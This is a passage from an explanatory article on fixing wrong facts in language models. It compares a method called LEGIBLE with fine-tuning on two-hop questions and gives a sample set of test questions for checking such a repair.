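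The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with CaKE, which adds practice questions that require reasoning with the new fact. The last two rows show how many facts of the same type, such as other people's citizenship, the models still got right after training.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions, ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
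| Two-hop questions, CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Two-hop questions, LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |
| Two-hop questions on the original facts, before training | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Similar facts kept, ordinary fine-tuning | 42% | 26% | 33% |
| Similar facts kept, LEGIBLE | 66% | 46% | 62% |

The choice of target activation explains the improvement. When Shi kept everything else the same but used the activation for an unrelated entity, accuracy was 15% to 23%. LEGIBLE did about equally well on questions whose description of the bridge did not appear in its training, so memorized phrases are unlikely to explain the improvement.

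The 62% to 71% figure depends on fairly lenient grading, which counts a question as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the answer to either of two wordings. Under a stricter rule that rejects answers that also name the bridge entity or the old answer, LEGIBLE still did better than ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 45% to 53% compared with 11% to 21%.

Real repairs may differ from these experiments because they often add a missing fact instead of replacing an existing one, but the failure also occurs in that case. On a benchmark of invented people linked to real places and things, ordinary fine-tuning scored 11% on Qwen2.5 and 17% on Llama 3, while LEGIBLE scored 41% and 49%. When the question named the real entity directly, the models scored about 67%.

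These results apply to models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Fonseka and Jha let their models write it out, so their results do not contradict the two-hop curse.

### Testing a repair

Passing the original probe shows only that the model can now state the fact. Suppose a developer has trained a model that used to name Pasternak as the author of *The Master and Margarita*. The following questions test the repair more fully:

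| Question after training | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *The Master and Margarita*? | Mikhail Bulgakov | The model did not learn the fact |
| In what year was the author of *The Master and Margarita* born? | 1891 | The model can state the fact but not use it |
| In which city was the author of *The Master and Margarita* born? | Kyiv | The model cannot use the fact in a new combination |
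| Who wrote *Doctor Zhivago*? | Boris Pasternak | The training damaged a similar fact |

The developer should keep the second and third questions out of the training data so that the model does not learn a shortcut from the title to the answer. The developer also has to probe Bulgakov's birth year and birthplace separately, and should run the questions with the thinking setting the model will use once deployed. A repair that works only with thinking may be good enough for an agent that always thinks before it answers, but not for a model that has to reply at once.
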